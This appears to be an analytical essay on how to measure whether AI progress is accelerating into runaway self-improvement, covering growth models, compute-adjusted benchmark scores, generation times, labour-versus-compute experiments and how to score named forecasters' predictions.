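One year of scores from Anthropic is too little to distinguish a single lasting change of pace from the start of runaway acceleration. More precise scores would help, but the two curves would still be nearly identical at first.

### Why a runaway looks ordinary at first

In the growth model where ability A rises at a rate proportional to A^r, an r above 1 leads to a singularity at some date T. At any earlier time t, the percentage growth rate is proportional to 1/(T − t), so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. If T is five years away, the growth rate takes two and a half years to double, then 15 months, then seven and a half months. Hiring or extra chips could also double the growth rate over the first two and a half years.

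Runaway growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth on a capability index. Suppose the efficiency of AI methods starts out growing about 2.7-fold a year, which adds 6.5 ECI points a year by the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use. With an r of 1.2, the runaway curve is less than one point ahead of an exponential curve after a year, a smaller gap than the full point between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It is about 3.6 points ahead after two years and 10 after three.

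The model predicts that if the pace doubled over the year to October 2026 because of a runaway with a constant r, it should double again by about April 2027. A one-time change of pace would not lead to a second doubling. But the second doubling could come later if development cycles cannot get much shorter, so its absence by April would not rule out a slower runaway.

Delays make the start even harder to see. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev works out what happens to a small extra gain in ability. Near the threshold, it grows at a rate of roughly:

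λ = d(R − 1) / (1 + dRτ)

- d is the rate at which the extra gain would fade without feedback.
- R is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, the gain grows.
- τ is the time an improvement takes to make later research more productive.

A steep line on a benchmark is poor evidence for or against a runaway. If d is 1 per year, τ is half a year and R is 1.1, the loop has passed the threshold, but the extra gain still takes about 11 years to double. If R is 2, it takes a little over a year. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings human-level AI forward by almost three years.

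### What a larger run buys

A developer can test the scaling law by publishing a loss forecast before a large run. It would first fix the training method, the text used to measure loss and the margin of error, then report the result after the run. Marin already does this, but its runs are much smaller than those of the leading companies. A company that wanted to keep its forecast secret could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code it could later use to prove that the forecast had not changed.

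The most useful measure is the share of the predicted gain that a training run achieves. Suppose a company expects ten times the compute to lower loss from 1.97 to 1.92, but the run ends at 1.94. The forecast is off by only about 1%, yet two-fifths of the gain is missing. If returns are diminishing faster than the scaling law predicts, such shortfalls should grow with scale, though changing the method during a run could hide them. An accurate forecast would support buying larger runs but would not help decide whether to expect runaway progress.

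A second experiment would test ability. A company would train several models with the same text and methods, each with ten times the compute of the last. Outside experts would then score them on private tasks written after training ended. Fading returns would appear as smaller gains from each tenfold step. The smaller models must not be trained on the largest one's answers, because that would give them some of the benefit of its size. The test also needs many tasks, since reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two models that succeed about half the time takes roughly 1,600 tasks for each model.

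### Growth that compute does not explain

To separate better methods from larger runs, researchers can subtract the points that extra training compute should have added:

adjusted score = index score − 15 × log₁₀(training compute)

Ten times the compute adds an estimated 15 ECI points. If methods keep improving steadily, scores adjusted for compute rise in a straight line over time. The line flattens if improvement slows and steepens if it accelerates.

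Adjusting for training compute can change the conclusion. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's index than a model released two months earlier. Todd pointed out that it cost about five times as much, which suggested it was about five times as large. If its training compute was also five times as large, that increase alone would account for about ten points, more than the actual gain. Todd noted that a company can't keep increasing compute at that rate.

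Toby Ord made a similar allowance for Mythos and got a speed-up of about 1.4 at Anthropic instead of 1.9, according to podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion.

The adjustment can mislead when a method works best in large runs, because the gain then depends on both the method and the compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for estimates of efficiency at several scales. A simpler measure is the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They report that better algorithms cut that compute 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Companies could repeat this measurement every few months, but methods that help such a small model may matter little for the largest ones.

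### Timing the generations

Generation time is the time from when researchers can first use a model to when they can first use a successor it helped build. Companies have these dates, but outsiders mostly see release dates, which also depend on safety testing and marketing. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. These may not be three generations, because a company can train models in parallel and one model may have contributed little to the next.

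A runaway, unlike steady progress, requires generations to get shorter without a matching fall in the gain from each. Even accurate dates can mislead at first, because the early intervals can be the same whether generations will keep getting shorter or soon reach a limit. If successive generations took 12, 9 and about 7 months, the next might take 5 months, or it might take 6 because testing and training could go no faster. Burtsev's model also implies that a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle, however much research a company does.

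### More AI researchers on the same chips

The most direct test of the compute bottleneck is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour but the same computing power for experiments. After a few months, graders who did not know which team was which would measure how much each had reduced the cost of training a large model. Only an AI company could do this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

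Doubling labour would probably reveal too little to tell the views apart. The table shows how much research effort rises with labour when compute stays fixed, using the formula that combines the two with equal weights.

| How easily labour replaces experiments | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.33× | 1.8× |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 1.41× | 3.2× |
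| Easily (elasticity 2) | 1.46× | 4.3× |

Managers could hardly tell a 41% gain from a 46% gain, but a tenfold increase clearly separates the cases. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast, because nobody knows what happens to progress when talent far exceeds compute.

The experiment would have to last long enough for teams to use up their backlog of easy ideas, or it would overstate the lasting benefit of extra labour. Graders should also measure results rather than activity, since agents can write a lot of code and run many experiments without improving a model.

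### Whether the speed-up keeps growing

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a recursive gain as one in which the next system, built with the current one's help, needs less effort for an equally large improvement or achieves more with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue through a sequence of systems. Faster progress alone does not establish this, because a company can move faster by adding people and chips even as each improvement takes more work. Companies would therefore have to record research effort as well as dates and scores.

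Anthropic and outside evaluators such as METR could do this by choosing the index, the models and the comparison periods in advance, since these choices affect the result. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, moving the assumed start of the faster pace from one model to the next raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.9 times to 4.3 times. By October 2027, the AECI should be about 58 points above its October 2025 level if the new pace holds, and about 84 points above it if the pace rises again by the same factor.

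Surveys are easier to run but provide a weaker test. Technical workers told METR that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate the gain above 1 among software engineers at AI companies. In METR's survey, that gain grew from 0.3 to 1 in a year, and growth by the same factor would bring the multiplier to 4.3 in March 2027.

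People often misjudge their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

### What each outcome predicts

The table assumes that companies keep increasing compute as before. "Returns fade" means that both larger runs and further research bring less and less.

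| Measurement | Returns fade | Steady progress | Runaway progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss forecast before a run | Falls short, by more at larger scales | Roughly accurate | Roughly accurate if the method stays the same |
| Same method at several sizes | Smaller gain from each tenfold step | Similar gain from each step | Similar gain, though a runaway does not require it |
| Growth after removing compute | Slows | Stays constant | Speeds up |
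| Generation time | Same or longer, with smaller gains | Roughly constant, with similar gains | Shorter, with gains that hold up |
| Ten times the AI labour, same experimental compute | Little extra progress | Some extra progress, then a limit | Large gains that continue as labour grows |
| Speed-up over several generations | Shrinks | Levels off | Keeps growing |

No single row in the table can establish a runaway. The strongest evidence would be faster growth after subtracting the contribution of compute, together with large gains from AI labour, both seen over at least three generations.

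### Saturated tests and secret data

Many tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for 2027 models, because tests hard enough for them did not yet exist. METR tries to avoid this problem by measuring how long people take to complete tasks, but few of its tasks are very long.

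METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes half the time. The estimate's upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The article gives the sample size as only 14. Two equally able models tested on 14 tasks each would have success rates at least about 19 percentage points apart roughly a third of the time.

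Even an accurately measured task length is hard to interpret. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. Scores can also fail to reflect real changes. Rodriguez reports that METR noted AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even as AI solved famous open problems.

Outsiders' limited access to unreleased models is a separate obstacle. The evidence against a single jump at Mythos came from unreleased models at Anthropic. Companies could publish internal scores after a delay, or give outside evaluators regular access to such models. On 5 November, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

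Data on compute are the hardest to get. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, and they found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. They ask companies to publish what shares of research spending go to people, experiments and AI labour. Companies could release these percentages without revealing their total budgets. Outsiders would also need a price index to estimate growth in real research effort, because wages and the cost of computing change very differently.

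### Forecasts with deadlines

On 4 May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". "Successor" should mean a model at least as capable as its builder, because large models can already build smaller ones without help, as Hindustan Times notes. The word "could" means the forecast can come true even if no company has let an AI try, so judging it may require a test.

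If the event did not happen, that alone would not show that Clark's 60% was unreasonable. Forecasters often score a probability p as (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Clark would score 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it did not. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a goal is a weaker claim than a forecast. Sam Altman called it an internal goal in October 2025 and said the company might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The Indian Express reports that by November 2026 OpenAI was "making strong progress" towards a model that could "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. The newer wording is easy to satisfy, since a model that only assists researchers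 can further progress. OpenAI would miss the original goal if people still had to direct each research project after 31 March 2028.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a bolder forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. They wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

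If no such AI researcher exists by 31 December 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the main forecast will have been wrong. Outsiders can't observe which team a company would rather have, so the forecasters should name a public test in advance and say how large a slowdown would void the forecast. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on METR's findings or Anthropic's own figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

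The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts should be scored too, because scoring only the latest version would hide errors that went in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) set later dates, but in the spring of 2026 the project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the AI-driven speed-up that the project inferred from METR's report in November.

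In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" on the current trajectory, if developers did not slow down (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). That implies about a two-thirds chance of no superintelligence by November 2027, so that outcome would not show his estimate was wrong. The arrival of superintelligence by then would suggest his estimate was too low. In his lectures he also spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which is hard to test because it doesn't include a probability.

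Christiano also said there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A clear slowdown before November 2030 would count against that outlook, unless governments or companies chose to slow down.

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. That forecast would be wrong if the best experts were still better in even one field. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, but that if nobody slowed down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

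More cautious forecasts also have deadlines. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave it 8%. A tripling would count heavily against the superforecasters, and METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at one company makes a tripling look more likely than it did in August 2025. Scott Alexander gives AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The absence of such AI would count against his forecast in 2045, but not in 2028.

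In his October essay, Ramez Naam argues that the software feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself without conceptual breakthroughs, though he says this conclusion should change as the data change. He ends with a list of things to track and predictions about newly released Anthropic data. His claim about the feedback loop would be wrong if each added ECI point raised research output by at least 15% over several generations, with training and experimental compute held fixed and no such breakthrough. His view of agent teams would be wrong if groups of 1,000 or 10,000 agents kept solving much harder problems than groups of 100, rather than just finishing more problems in the same time.
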